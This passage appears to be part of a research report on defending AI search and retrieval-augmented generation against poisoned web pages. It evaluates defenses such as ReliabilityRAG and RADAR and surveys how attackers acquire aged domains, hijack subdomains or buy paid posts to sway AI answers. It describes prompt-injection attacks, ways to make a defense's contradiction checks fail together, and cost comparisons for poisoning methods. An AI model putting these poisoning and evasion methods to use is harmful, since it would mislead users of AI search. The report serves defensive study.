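ReliabilityRAG comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let *k* be the number of documents and *m* the number of honest ones. Let ε₁ be the chance that the smaller model wrongly reports a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ the chance that it misses one between an honest answer and a malicious one. Suppose the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents, and

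ε₁ < *μ*/*m* and ε₂ < ((1 − *μ*)*m* − 1) / ((1 + *δ*)*em*)

for some constants *μ* between 0 and ½ and *δ* between 0 and 1, where *e* is about 2.718. Then the chance that the chosen set contains any malicious document shrinks exponentially as *k* grows.

The proof first shows that the largest honest set stays large if false contradictions are rare, because each one can remove at most one honest document from it. It then shows that a malicious document can join a large honest set only if the smaller model misses its contradiction with every member. If the model misses a quarter of contradictions, the chance of it missing all eight in a set of eight documents is about one in 65,000.

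This calculation assumes that the misses are independent, but an attacker can try to make them correlated. Shen and colleagues found that the smaller model rarely detects a contradiction between "A" and "A or B". An attacker who wants the system to answer B can therefore plant a page that supports "A or B", and the model may miss its contradictions with all the honest pages at once.

In a test with 50 documents and the malicious one placed first, this trick raised the share of queries in which the malicious document reached the final set from 61% to 72%. The vaguer lie did not reduce accuracy, however, because the language model often chose A when it also saw honest pages that supported A.

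The conditions on the error rates are also demanding. For 20 documents, four of them malicious, and *μ* = ¼, ε₁ must be below 1.6% and ε₂ below about 25%. The smaller model's overall error rate is about 9% on a standard test and 30% on a deliberately difficult one. Some of those errors wouldn't matter here, so the guarantee could still cover the model, but rates this high make that doubtful.

Simulations provide better support for small sets of documents. With ε₁ at 5% and ε₂ at 20% or 40%, malicious documents almost never entered the largest set until the attacker controlled about three of 10 documents or seven of 20.

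Those totals include only relevant documents, and real searches may return few of them. In the researchers' data from Google, the share of documents containing the correct answer was 26%, 31% and 19% across three sets of questions. At those rates, about two or three of ten results would contain the answer, so three planted pages that agree with each other could form the largest set even though the attacker controls less than a third of the list.

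The method also has trouble with contested questions, because honest sources contradict each other. Honest writers might split into several camps on whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, and a handful of coordinated posts could then be the largest consistent group. On an invented topic, the attacker's pages may be the only ones, and the method would accept them all.

### How well it worked

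Shen and colleagues tested the method on three sets of factual questions and a task of writing short biographies. They collected Google results for each question and replaced one with a malicious text. The table shows accuracy on 100 questions about recent events and a quality score out of 100 for 50 biographies. For these results, GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers using ten results per query, and the malicious text contained instructions for the model to give the attacker's answer (prompt injection). RobustRAG is an earlier defense that combines keywords from separate answers.

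| Task and defense | No attack | Malicious text first | Malicious text last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, no defense | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| Questions, RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| Questions, ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |
| Biographies, no defense | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| Biographies, RobustRAG | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| Biographies, ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG prevented most of the damage from attacks and barely reduced performance when there was no attack. It also preserved the quality of the biographies, whereas RobustRAG's keyword method lost much of the detail. Results were similar when the malicious text contained false statements instead of instructions.

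The results without a defense suggest that demoting new domains could backfire. For biographies, the malicious text did far more damage in last place than in first. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, accuracy on the questions was 49% with the text first and 12% with it last. Shen and colleagues suggest that Mistral-7B gives more weight to whatever comes last in its prompt. A system that moves thyroidfacts.example to the bottom of the list but still passes the whole list to the model could therefore make the kelp article more influential. The effect varies by model and task, so a company would need to test its own system or remove the lowest-ranked pages altogether.

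The experiment is weaker evidence about whether search rank indicates reliability. Shen and colleagues argue that rank is hard to fake because search engines have fought manipulation for more than two decades, partly through link scores. But they re-sorted Google's results with a program that scores each snippet's relevance to the question, so the ranks they used mainly reflected relevance. An attacker can improve relevance by writing a text that answers the question directly. The researchers also placed the malicious text at a position they chose, so the experiment doesn't measure how hard it would be for an attacker to reach that position.

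For longer lists, ReliabilityRAG samples documents instead of comparing all of them. In the tests, it drew 20 pairs from a list of 50, asked the model to answer from each pair, and looked for the largest consistent set of answers. Each document's sampling weight was 10% lower than that of the document ranked just above it, so the first document had about 10% of the total weight and the last about 0.06%.

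This made the top position very valuable to an attacker. The malicious document reached the final set in 61% of queries when it ranked first, 12% when it ranked 25th and under 1% when it ranked 50th. With Mistral-7B, the attacker's answer appeared for about 22% of questions when the malicious document ranked first, a higher rate than with RobustRAG.

Neither version of the method was tested with domain age, but the sampling version could easily use it because Shen and colleagues designed it to accept any reliability score. They mention PageRank as a possible source. If a system cut the weight of newly registered domains to a tenth of the usual value, a new domain in first place would have about 1.1% of the total weight, roughly what the 22nd document normally gets. Judging by the results for position 25, this might reduce the attacker's success at reaching the final set from about 61% to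 roughly 12%. The lower weight would reduce an honest new clinic's influence just as much, and it would not affect an attacker with an old domain.

### Rating sources by how often they agree

A system can also estimate a source's reliability from its record on other questions. Shen and colleagues describe RA-RAG, which estimates each source's reliability in advance and then weights its vote accordingly. Such methods usually start by giving every source equal weight. They find the majority answer to each of many questions, rate each source by how often it agreed with the majority, and recount the votes using those ratings as weights. They repeat this until the ratings stop changing.

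Suppose the hospital agrees with the weighted majority on 90% of thyroid questions and two wellness blogs each agree on 40%. If the system adds up the ratings, the hospital's answer to the kelp question beats the blogs' answer by 0.9 to 0.8, whereas a simple majority vote would have chosen the blogs' answer.

This kind of rating could replace domain age for established sites, since it measures what they publish rather than how long they have owned a domain. It is of little use for a ten-day-old site that has answered few questions. For such a site, domain age could set the starting value, and the rating could take over as the site builds a record. An honest clinic could then earn trust within weeks instead of waiting for its domain to pass an age cutoff.

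An attacker could improve a site's record by adding accurate pages, as with ratings based on a site's articles. A group of planted sites could also vote for each other, though batch detection might let the system count sites registered together as one voter. Counting them this way would also strengthen ReliabilityRAG, which an attacker can defeat by having more pages than anyone else.

Shen and colleagues note that RA-RAG has not been shown to withstand deliberate attacks. They also describe CrAM, which takes a credibility score for each passage from an outside source and reduces the language model's attention to passages with low scores. A company could feed domain age into CrAM in the same way, but it would need access to the model's internal workings, which rules out most models that companies rent.

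### RADAR's memory of earlier answers

Search results change from day to day, and an attacker can keep adding pages. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, propose a defense that remembers its previous answer to a question. Like ReliabilityRAG, it first gets a separate answer from each document and compares them in pairs. It then chooses which documents to keep by minimizing a total cost:

- For each document it keeps, it pays *F*, which measures how strongly the document contradicts the others. Contradicting a document that agrees with many others costs more.
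- For each document it drops, it pays *S*, which is higher if the document agrees with many others and ranks near the top.
- For each pair that it splits, keeping one and dropping the other, it pays *M*, which measures how well the two agree.

A standard method called minimum cut finds the cheapest choice exactly, without checking every possible set.

When the user asks again later, RADAR adds its old answer to the graph as if it were another document. It calculates how strongly to believe that answer using Bayes' rule:

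*S*(old) = *πL* / (*πL* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *L*))

Here *π* is how well the old answer agreed with the documents available at the time, and *L* is how well it agrees with the new ones. Suppose RADAR's answer last week was that kelp tablets cannot replace thyroid medication, with *π* = 0.8. If this week's pages mostly agree and *L* = 0.7, the belief rises to 0.90. If an attacker has flooded the results and *L* = 0.2, the belief falls to 0.50, whereas the new pages alone would have given 0.2.

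The memory slows an attacker, but it also slows the system's response to real changes. Chen, Lyu and colleagues therefore built a test of 500 questions whose correct answers change over time, with 50 web pages per question at each date. The language model DeepSeek generated both the attacks and the answers. The other defenses had no memory, so the researchers gave them all the earlier pages as well as the new ones. The table shows the results for prompt injection.

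| Defense | Correct, no attack | Correct, malicious text first | Attacker's answer, malicious text first | Correct, malicious text last | Attacker's answer, malicious text last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 12.4% | 87.0% | 19.3% | 79.4% |
| RobustRAG | 67.5% | 61.3% | 18.6% | 67.4% | 7.9% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 70.6% | 53.6% | 42.7% | 68.7% | 6.0% |
| RADAR | 74.0% | 63.6% | 17.9% | 70.1% | 6.0% |

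RADAR was clearly better than ReliabilityRAG when the malicious text came first, and about equal when it came last. The setup probably exaggerates the gap, because ReliabilityRAG had to work with a growing set of old and possibly malicious pages. In a simpler test without changes over time, also with 50 documents and the malicious text first, RADAR answered 72% of questions correctly and ReliabilityRAG 67%. With no attack, RADAR did worse than InstructRAG (74% correct versus 83%) when the researchers gave the other systems only their previous answer instead of all the old pages.

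The two systems' use of rank may explain part of the difference. With 50 documents, RADAR's formula gives the first one only about 2.7 times the rank weight of the last, while ReliabilityRAG's sampling gives it about 175 times as much. The more a system relies on any one signal, including domain age, the more an attacker gains by faking it. If a system gave a 20-year-old domain 175 times the weight of a new one, attackers would have a very strong incentive to buy old domains.

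Chen, Lyu and colleagues did not test domain age either. RADAR's memory would help little with new topics, because it has no earlier answer the first time someone asks about an invented treatment. If RADAR's first answer comes from thyroidfacts.example, its memory will then support the false claim when the first correction appears.

### Do models act on warnings about sources?

General warnings in the prompt seem to have a limited effect. *SafeSearch* (2025) tests AI search agents that come across unreliable websites. In the worst case, GPT-4.1-mini produced the harmful output 90.5% of the time, and a reminder in the prompt gave only limited protection. A later version of the paper covers 17 models and 300 test cases, including misinformation and prompt injection.

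Models may also miss warning signs in a web address. *MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports serious weaknesses in how web-browsing AI agents handle disguised malicious addresses. This fits with the test in which Perplexity accepted an imitation site that called itself official.

But a reminder to be careful applies equally to every source, so it doesn't help the model tell them apart the way a registration date could, since dates differ between sources. The defense by Luo and colleagues suggests that models act on source-specific information. When GPT-4.1 had only written instructions describing six kinds of risk with examples, it added warnings to 17 of the 46 risky answers. With HtmlLLM's verdict on each link, it added warnings to 36.

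Wrong information can also do harm. With PhishLLM, which missed 81 of the 83 malicious links, the agent added warnings to only 12 answers, five fewer than with no detector. The difference could be chance, but the model may have treated links as safe because the detector didn't flag them. A note that a domain was registered in 2004 could likewise lead a model to treat a site as safe, even if an attacker bought the domain last month.

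Luo and colleagues also noticed that the agent sometimes overruled a detector that had wrongly flagged an official website, especially for software downloads and cryptocurrency. The agent apparently recognized the site from its training. This would protect well-known brands from false alarms, but not a clinic that opened last week, because it would not be in the training data yet.

None of these tests gave a model a domain's registration date and measured whether its answer changed. Researchers could do this without publishing anything on the web by giving a model two contradictory passages, labeling one domain as ten days old and the other as ten years old, and then swapping the labels. If the model's answer switches to whichever passage has the older label, it is using the date. Repeating the test with a single passage would show whether the model warns the user when its only source is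 new. Putting the correct answer in the passage from the new domain would show how often the label causes the model to answer incorrectly.

The test should also include pages that contain claims about their own age. The owner of thyroidfacts.example can write "trusted since 1998" in the article, or copy the format of the system's notes. A system would need to keep its records separate from the passage text, and researchers would need to check that the model relies on the record when the two conflict.

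## How attackers obtain old or trusted domains

A system with access to registration data can check a new site's claim to be "trusted since 1998", but an attacker can also obtain a domain that really is old. An aged domain is one that somebody has held or bought so that its age makes it look established. Letting a domain age for a few months costs almost nothing extra, and an attacker who posts on an established platform doesn't need a domain. Most of these methods leave traces that an AI search company could look for.

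### Waiting

The simplest method is to register a domain and leave it unused until it is old enough to pass a rule based on registration date. The domain can also pass a check on the age of its first certificate if the attacker requests one early. Waiting does not produce links from other sites or a record of accurate articles.

Interisle reports that some criminals deliberately wait before using a domain, because blocklist scoring systems rate young domains as less trustworthy. It counted 2.32 million domains created in 2024 that were added to blocklists between June and December 2025. All of them were at least five months old when they were listed, so a rule that flags domains under 90 days old would not have caught them at that point. Some had probably been in use for months before anyone noticed, so not all of the delay was deliberate.

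Attackers seem less likely to wait several years before using a domain. Only about a tenth of the malicious domains in *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* were at least three years old when detected, and some of those were legitimate sites that had been hacked.

Liu, Li and Xu (2021), in *Strategically Aged Domain Detection*, tried to detect such domains when they become active. They work for Palo Alto Networks, which sells DNS filtering, and used its passive DNS data to rank domains by traffic. They classed a domain in the bottom 75% as dormant and one in the top 5% as highly active. Their detector flagged domains that stayed dormant for a long time and then suddenly became highly active. In September 2021 it found about 26,000 a day, and their traffic on the day they became highly active averaged 11.3 times its earlier level.

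Of the flagged domains, 3.8% were malicious, compared with 1.27% of newly registered domains. Another 19% were suspicious, including parked domains and nearly empty pages, and 2% were adult or gambling sites. These shares add up to 24.8%, although the article's summary gives 22.27%. The other three-quarters fell into none of these groups. The name "strategically aged" is therefore too strong, because a domain can get a burst of traffic without anyone planning it, for example when a small charity appears on television.

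The clearest examples of planning ahead come from espionage. The attackers behind the SolarWinds intrusion registered their control domain in 2018 and left it almost idle for two years before its traffic rose about 165-fold. The case of fiorichiari.com is closer to web search. Its owner registered the domain on 27 July 2021, and traffic to its randomly generated, interlinked pages rose sharply 64 days later. A rule that flags domains less than 30 days old would have missed the site by then, while a 90-day rule would have flagged it for another 26 days.

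A burst of traffic is a useful sign of malware, which has to contact its control server, and of phishing, which needs victims to visit. But a page written for an AI search engine may need only a few visits from crawlers, so the owner of thyroidfacts.example could leave the domain empty for a year and then publish the kelp article without causing a burst.

The date when a domain first shows any activity would be more useful than its registration date. Unit 42, the research group at Palo Alto Networks, built a detector that examines domains when it first observes DNS traffic to them, because its detector for new registrations misses aged domains. An AI search company could record when its crawler first found real content on a site. An attacker can defeat this too by publishing harmless articles while the domain ages, but that takes more work than leaving the domain empty.

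### Re-registering lapsed names

When a domain's registration lapses, existing links to it remain, and some software and databases continue to rely on it. A new registrant inherits these links and dependencies. Specialist companies compete to register valuable names the moment a registry deletes them, a practice called drop-catching.

An attacker who re-registers an expired domain can get past link scores and old lists of reputable sites, but not an age rule, because re-registration resets the creation date. Buying the domain before the registry deletes it keeps the original date. Lauinger and colleagues found that re-registration is common, but their figures include buyers with ordinary motives.

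*The Abandoned Side of the Internet* (2014) reports that 214 expired domain names in the database of who runs Europe's networks still controlled 773 blocks of 256 internet addresses each and 54 independently run networks. Anyone who re-registered one of these names could have acted on the former owner's behalf. About 90% of the networks and address blocks were still in use.

AI training data has a similar weakness. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) studied image datasets made up of lists of web addresses. Each user downloads the images separately, so someone who buys an expired domain on the list can change what later users receive. They estimated that $60 worth of domains would have been enough to control 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. They did not test AI search, but a search index has the same problem if it keeps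 a site's old score after the domain changes owners.

Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced a policy against expired-domain abuse, which is buying an expired name and repurposing it mainly to manipulate search rankings. The policy allows using an old name for a new, original site, according to Search Engine Roundtable. Whether a site violates the policy therefore depends on the buyer's purpose, which domain records don't show, but comparing certificate and registration dates can reveal that the name changed hands.

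### Buying news titles

Someone who buys a site before it closes gets its registration date, its links, its archive and a name that readers recognize. Ponsford (2026) reports in *Press Gazette exposé of parasite SEO firm removed from Google results* that Clickout Media, a British marketing company, bought several news sites so it could use their reputations with Google to promote online casinos. In some cases it fired the journalists and replaced them with AI-powered writers.

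The company later bought three sports sites, She Kicks, Football Blog and Sportscasting, and all three introduced AI-generated reporters. *AI reporters churn out error-strewn stories for football websites* (Waugh, 2026) found their articles full of errors and fabrications. An AI search engine that checked registration dates and links would not have flagged the sites, since their domains and reputations were genuine.

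An age rule could have favored the wrong site after Clickout bought Gambling Insider, a trade publication, for a price that iGB Affiliate puts at up to 14 million. The former publisher apparently started again as Global Gaming Insider, whose test version launched in October 2025 with news going back only to 4 September. A rule based on age would trust Gambling Insider under Clickout more than the former publisher's new site.

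Checking a publication's buyer may be more informative than checking the publication itself. 404 Media's *Deadspin Is Becoming a Gambling Referral Site* describes the sale of the sports site Deadspin to Lineup Publishing, whose own website had gone up only days before the announcement. All of Deadspin's writers lost their jobs. To use this information, a search system would have to connect the two companies, whose deal was publicly announced in this case.

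Google removed some of Clickout's sites from its results after Press Gazette reported on them. It also temporarily removed Press Gazette's investigation because of a bogus copyright complaint. These cases show that the method works, but there does not seem to be a count of how many news titles have changed hands this way.

### Taking over part of a live site

Suppose a hospital points the subdomain events.hospital.example to a cloud service, then cancels the service and forgets to delete the DNS record. An attacker who can claim the abandoned address at the cloud company controls what appears on the subdomain. The attacker's page benefits from the hospital domain's registration date and reputation. A new certificate for the subdomain would appear in the certificate logs, which may reveal the takeover.

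Few published figures exist on this method. In DCNN Magazine's *Infoblox unveils 2025 DNS Threat Landscape Report*, the security company Infoblox says that attackers exploit DNS errors to hijack existing domains, but the article gives no count. Hacking is better documented, though the phishing studies' estimates of how common it is vary widely.

Some methods don't require a break-in. Many websites have a search page that repeats whatever the visitor typed, so a spammer can create a link to a trusted site that displays the spammer's text. *GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an earlier study that found 3.2 million addresses of this kind, of which 77% promoted adult content and 20% gambling. An AI search company could counter this by ignoring other sites' search pages.

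These methods have had little success in AI search so far, judging by the redirection pages Chen and colleagues tested. But those pages were old-fashioned spam, and a well-written medical article on a hospital's forgotten subdomain might do better.

### Paying a trusted site to host a page

An attacker can also rent space on a reputable site. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe* (2026) defines site reputation abuse as publishing third-party content on a site mainly to benefit from the ranking signals the site earned with its own material. PPC Land (2026) reports that Google's examples include payday-loan reviews on an education site and rankings of casinos on a medical site.

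Google announced a policy against this in March 2024 and began enforcing it that May. Its staff review cases by hand, and a penalty affects only the offending section of a site. Many of the early penalties concerned coupon pages and sponsored articles. Google initially exempted publishers whose editors oversaw the third-party content, but ended the exemption in November 2024. The policy was still not part of the ranking algorithm at that time. Manual review is likely to be too slow to catch a false story that needs to stay up for only a few days.

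In November 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's anti-spam policy. JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) reports the Commission's concern that the policy affects a common and legitimate way for publishers to earn money. Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* argues that paid placement misleads users and notes that a German court had dismissed a similar claim against the policy.

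Since 30 August 2026, these penalties have not affected searches made in the European Economic Area, according to Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). Google may instead separate the offending section from the rest of the site so that, over time, the section ranks on its own. AI search engines that rely on Google's results may therefore receive different pages for the same question in Paris and New York. Those that use another index don't benefit from the policy.

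Separation is probably the more useful idea for AI search. A casino page that appeared last month on a 20-year-old medical site could then count as a month old. Separation also avoids a conflict with Google's advice to publishers. *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) says that moving such content to a new domain is far less likely to cause problems than moving it to another established site, but a strict age rule would penalize publishers who did so.

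### GEOHunter and the market for paid posts

The most detailed evidence about posts on established platforms comes from China. Tang and colleagues mapped a network of accounts that publish promotional articles for paying clients on Bilibili, Baidu's Baijiahao and 360kuai. They started by paying a GEO company for two articles about an invented business, then worked outward from the accounts that published them:

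1. A language model picked out the names of likely clients from the accounts' other article titles.
2. The researchers searched the platforms for those names and collected every account with a matching title.
3. They added an account to the network if it had promoted several clients, shared titles with another account for the same client, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.
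4. They searched the new accounts for more client names and repeated the process until it found few new accounts.

This produced 3,755 accounts. The researchers collected articles from 2,016 of them, excluded 31 genuine news outlets, and analyzed the remaining 1,985. These accounts had published 466,357 articles that the researchers inferred were promotional, which the paper calls placements.

The researchers bought two of the articles and inferred that the other placements were paid. Only 11% name an identified client in the title, and they classified the rest using wording, a text classifier or the account's history. A human annotator agreed with the labels for 89% of 153 Bilibili articles.

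The test of account membership was weaker. The rule accepted 60 of the 65 accounts that the annotator judged to be in the network, but it also accepted five of the seven judged to be independent, so some of the 1,985 may be ordinary publishers. The search also missed accounts, including an estimated third of those it could have reached on Bilibili.

The accounts had almost no audience, with a median of nine followers on Bilibili. Most looked like news outlets or experts. In the main Bilibili group, 68% published a placement as their first article. Their clients mainly sold ordinary consumer goods and services, although health products accounted for 17% of the placements for lesser-known clients and financial services for 14%.

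Tang and colleagues found that 250 of the accounts had identifiers from Bilibili's earlier numbering system but first posted in 2024 or later. Another 69 had started posting again after at least a year of silence. This is the account-level version of domain aging. Checking registration dates would miss these accounts, but checking for a late first post or a long gap between posts would catch them. None of the main Bilibili accounts had posted ordinary content for a year before turning to promotion, so the network's operators seem not to have tried to build a genuine history.

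The researchers then put nine shopping and service questions to nine AI assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Baidu's Wenxin. The answers cited 1,580 different pages that the researchers could retrieve.

| Standard | Which cited pages count | Share of cited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Pages by an account in the network | 4.5% |
| Extended | The above, plus pages elsewhere with a matching title or a network account's byline | 7.2% |
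| Broad | The above, plus any page that names the client in question | 20% |

The strict figure misses copies on other websites, while the broad figure includes genuine reviews and news about the client. Removing genuine news outlets and mistaken matches lowers the first two figures to 3.9% and 5.8%. These shares don't apply to AI search as a whole, because the researchers chose questions that the network's articles were written to answer.

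Pages by network accounts made up 18% of Wenxin's citations, and many were on Baidu's own platform. None of ChatGPT's citations met the strict or extended standard, though 16% named a client. The researchers tested ChatGPT through an API with old GPT-4o models, so the current product may behave differently.

In a second test with 14 questions, answers named the network's client 52% of the time and the leading brand in the category 68% of the time. Clients with more placements did not get more mentions. Some clients also have independent coverage, so the study cannot show that the placements caused the mentions.

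In one 27-month campaign, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles naming a bicycle brand, many of which called it the "king" of its market. Wenxin repeated this ranking in two of three answers. Google's AI Overviews named a rival as king and attributed the brand's title to commercial promotion.

In March 2026, a national television program exposed the business of paid articles for AI assistants, using ranked lists as its example. Ranking titles fell from 50% of the main Bilibili accounts' placements in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, and titles phrased as buyers' questions became more common. The number of accounts posting each month did not fall. A filter for ranked lists would have become less useful within months, but a filter for coordinated accounts might still have worked.

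### What each method costs

Holding domains for a year is cheap. The wholesale price of a .com name rose to $10.97 a year on 1 November 2026 (Domain Name Wire, 2026), and ICANN's $0.20 fee brings the total to $11.17 (*.com Wholesale Price Rises to $11.17 on November 1, 2026*, 2026). Holding 1,000 .com names for a year therefore costs $11,170 plus the registrar's markup. At $0.49 each, the lowest first-year price Interisle mentions, 1,000 names would cost $490.

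Waiting adds even less to an attacker's costs. Registrants pay for a full year in advance, so leaving a domain idle for 30 or 180 days does not increase the fee. Only a cutoff of more than a year would force the attacker to renew, which would add at least $11,170 for 1,000 .com names. The cheapest names can become much more expensive at renewal because many discounts apply only to the first year.

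An attacker who wants forty .com health sites to make a claim look widely accepted would pay about $447 for a year. Liu and colleagues paid a generative engine optimization (GEO) company $14 and got 13 posts on five platforms within 28 minutes. At that price, $447 would buy about 415 posts, and the attacker wouldn't have to wait for new domains to age.

| Method | What it gets past | Published price | Evidence of scale | Possible trace |
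|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Registration date, and certificate date if requested early | $0.49 to about $11 per domain for the first year | 2.32 million domains from 2024 blocklisted at five months or older | Late first content or a burst of traffic |
| Re-registering a lapsed name | Link scores and old reputation lists | Ordinary fee, or more at auction | 214 lapsed names controlling European network records | Certificates or captures older than the registration |
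| Buying a news title | Domain age, links and site history | Up to 14 million for one trade title | Individual cases | New writers, subjects and outgoing links |
| Hacking a site or taking over a subdomain | The main domain's age and reputation | None found | A quarter to 80% of phishing domains, for hacking | Unusual content or a new certificate on one part of the site |
| Renting space on a trusted site | The host's age and reputation | None found | Individual cases | A section unlike the rest of the site |
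| Posting on a platform | The host's age and reputation | $14 for 13 posts | 466,357 inferred placements in one network | Copied titles and coordinated accounts |

The prices come from single purchases, list prices and one reported sale, so the table gives only a rough idea of the price differences. Even so, the cheapest methods clearly get past an age rule.

### What a rule can achieve even if attackers can evade it

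An age rule could still discourage attackers who depend on large numbers of cheap domains. Criminals seldom renew their domains. Only 0.5% of registrations under .bond, an ending popular with bulk buyers, were renewed in 2025, compared with the usual 74% to 75% for .com and .net. A cutoff of more than a year would make these buyers pay for a renewal or switch to another method. It would do little to deter someone who wants to spread a single false claim, because they need only one domain and would pay only an extra $11.

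A 180-day minimum domain age would mostly slow attackers who need a particular name and cannot predict it. Election dates are known years in advance, so an attacker can register an election-themed domain early enough to pass the cutoff. Nobody knows the name of the next disease outbreak, so a site named after it would still be new when people started searching. But an attacker could keep a stock of old domains with general names, such as dailyhealthbulletin.example, and publish about any event the day it happens.

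Using domain age as a defense would also push some attackers toward established platforms. This could help if the platforms act, because they can see login records and contact details that an AI search company cannot, and they can delete a whole group of accounts at once. If the platforms do nothing, attackers get a cheaper method and a more trustworthy-looking address.

### Detecting changes of owner, host or content

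A search company could respond to the trade in old domains by resetting a site's age whenever the site appears to change hands. If somebody bought a 15-year-old football site last month and replaced its writers, the system would treat it as one month old. Such changes are hard to recognize without also resetting sites that have only been redesigned.

Re-registration is the easiest change to recognize, because it resets the domain's creation date. Private sales are much harder to recognize, since they don't change that date and the owner's name is rarely in the public record. A new registrar or new name servers may indicate a sale, but honest owners change these too. Dai, Davison and Qi inferred changes of ownership from page text and found that they were a weak sign of spam.

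Changes in traffic also produce many false alarms. At the rates that Liu, Li and Xu reported, their detector would flag about 990 malicious domains a day along with 25,000 others. A flag may therefore justify a closer look at a site, but not its removal. Cyber Security News describes a later Unit 42 detector for stockpiled domains that uses more than 300 features and draws on certificate logs and passive DNS. It looks for signs that attackers have automated their work, so it is probably more useful against an attacker with hundreds of domains than against one with a single domain.

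Changes in content are probably the best clue that a news site has been bought. Reporters at Aftermath, a games news site, used the Wayback Machine to work out when Clickout rebranded its website. A program could check archived pages to see whether a site's regular writers disappeared, its subjects changed or it began linking to casinos. An AI search company with its own crawler already has much of this material. An attacker could avoid detection by keeping the old writers and changing the site slowly, but paying them would make the attack far more expensive.

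For posts on platforms, relationships between accounts seem more informative than the history of any single account. On Bilibili, Tang and colleagues found that for a typical client, in 61.5% of the weeks when an account posted about that client, another account did too, compared with 29.4% expected by chance. Some pairs of accounts copied each other's titles across platforms, with a median delay of 32 minutes. The researchers recommend treating pages from such a group as dependent evidence. A search company could do the same with domains registered in one batch. Newspapers that print the same agency report would also look coordinated, but counting the report only once would do little harm.

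No published test has measured how well any of these methods would protect an AI search engine. Researchers could start with the news sites that Clickout bought, because reporters have identified many of them and web archives hold copies from before and after the sales. They could run a change detector on those copies and on a matched group of sites that had new editors, redesigns or honest buyers. This would show how soon the detector flagged each takeover and how many legitimate sites it reset by mistake.

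## What filtering by age costs legitimate new sites

A detector that looks for changes of owner will sometimes reset a legitimate old site's age by mistake, but a plain age rule does most of its harm to legitimate sites that really are new. Suppose an AI search engine checks 100,000 domains, of which 360 (0.36%) are malicious, the rate Zhang and colleagues reported in their audit. If an age rule catches 70% of the malicious domains and wrongly flags 2% of the 99,640 legitimate ones, it flags 252 malicious domains and about 1,993 legitimate ones, so only 11% of the flagged domains are malicious.

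Both error rates are assumptions. The 70% is generous, since a 30-day rule would have caught only 30% to 50% of the attacker-created domains detected in early 2026. The 2% is harder to judge, because nobody has published the registration dates of the domains that AI search engines cite. Interisle's totals for 2025 imply that about 2.8% of generic domains are less than 30 days old at any time, but many of those have no website.

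A rule based only on age flags every new domain and no others, so the malicious share of the domains it flags equals the malicious share of new domains in the results. Interisle put the malicious share of all new generic domains at 10%, so 11% is plausible for those in the results.

| Malicious share of domains | Malicious domains caught | Legitimate domains wrongly flagged | Malicious domains flagged, per 100,000 | Legitimate domains flagged, per 100,000 | Malicious share of flagged domains |
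|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36% | 70% | 2% | 252 | 1,993 | 11% |
| 0.36% | 40% | 2% | 144 | 1,993 | 7% |
| 0.36% | 100% | 2% | 360 | 1,993 | 15% |
| 0.36% | 70% | 0.35% | 252 | 349 | 42% |
| 10% | 70% | 2% | 7,000 | 1,800 | 80% |
| 10% | 70% | 10% | 7,000 | 9,000 | 44% |

Catching more malicious domains barely raises the share of flagged domains that are malicious, because there are so few to catch. Lowering the false-positive rate raises it much more. The fourth row uses the detection and false-positive rates reported in *PREDATOR*, and most of the flagged domains are still legitimate. With 70% detection, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.25% before half of the flagged domains were malicious.

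In the first row, the rule removes about eight legitimate domains for each malicious one. An operator should therefore use it only if citing one malicious site does more than about eight times as much harm as losing one legitimate site.

The rule looks far better for a search about an unknown shop. If a tenth of the domains in the results are malicious, as in the fifth row, 80% of the flagged domains are malicious. But small shops open all the time, so these results probably also contain more new legitimate sites. In the last row, a tenth of the legitimate shops are new, and most of the flagged domains are again legitimate. An operator would have to measure both the share of domains that are malicious and the share of legitimate sites that are new before concluding that the rule is justified for shopping searches.

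### How many new domains are harmful

Unit 42's *Newly Registered Domains* advises companies to block new domains or watch them closely. Its study counted a domain as new for 32 days after it was registered or changed owners, according to Help Net Security's *Should you block newly registered domains?*. The study found that over 70% of these domains were "malicious or otherwise potentially harmful". Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, the company Unit 42 belongs to, later classed only 1.27% of newly registered domains as malicious. Most of the difference is probably because the first figure includes "potentially harmful" domains.

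Other counts are much closer to the low figure. When Nosyk and colleagues assembled a comparison group of ordinary new domains, they removed about 1 million that appeared on blocklists and kept 19 million, which suggests that roughly 5% were malicious. *Early Detection of Spam Domains with Passive DNS and SPF* (2022) used a labeled sample of new domains that left out doubtful cases. Of these, 2,392 were used for spam and 37,832 were not, so about 6% were spam domains.

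Blocklists miss some bad domains, so these shares may be too low. *DarkDNS* reports that blocklists flagged only 5% of 42,358 domains that disappeared soon after registration, although two large registrars told the researchers that most such domains are malicious. But a site that vanishes within a day is unlikely to reach an AI answer, so these missed domains matter less here than for email filtering.

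DNSFilter, which sells software for blocking domains, warns its customers that even if 80% of phishing domains are new, phishers use only a small share of all new domains.

### False positives at companies that block domains

Few companies publish their error rates. According to CircleID, WhoisXML API, which sells domain data, says it cut the false-positive rate of a malicious-domain prediction feed from 3% to 1.66%. The feed also uses the registrar and top-level domain, so a rule based only on age would probably do worse.

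Akamai, which runs security services for large websites, flagged almost 79 million domains in the first half of 2022, according to Tilborghs's *Flagging 13 Million Malicious Domains in 1 Month with Newly Observed Domains* (2022). SiliconANGLE's *Akamai detects 79M malicious domain names in first half of the year* (2022) gives 329 false positives, or 0.00042%. This is a share of the flagged domains, not of the legitimate ones, so it cannot be compared with the earlier figure, although it looks thousands of times better. The 329 can also include only the mistakes that somebody noticed.

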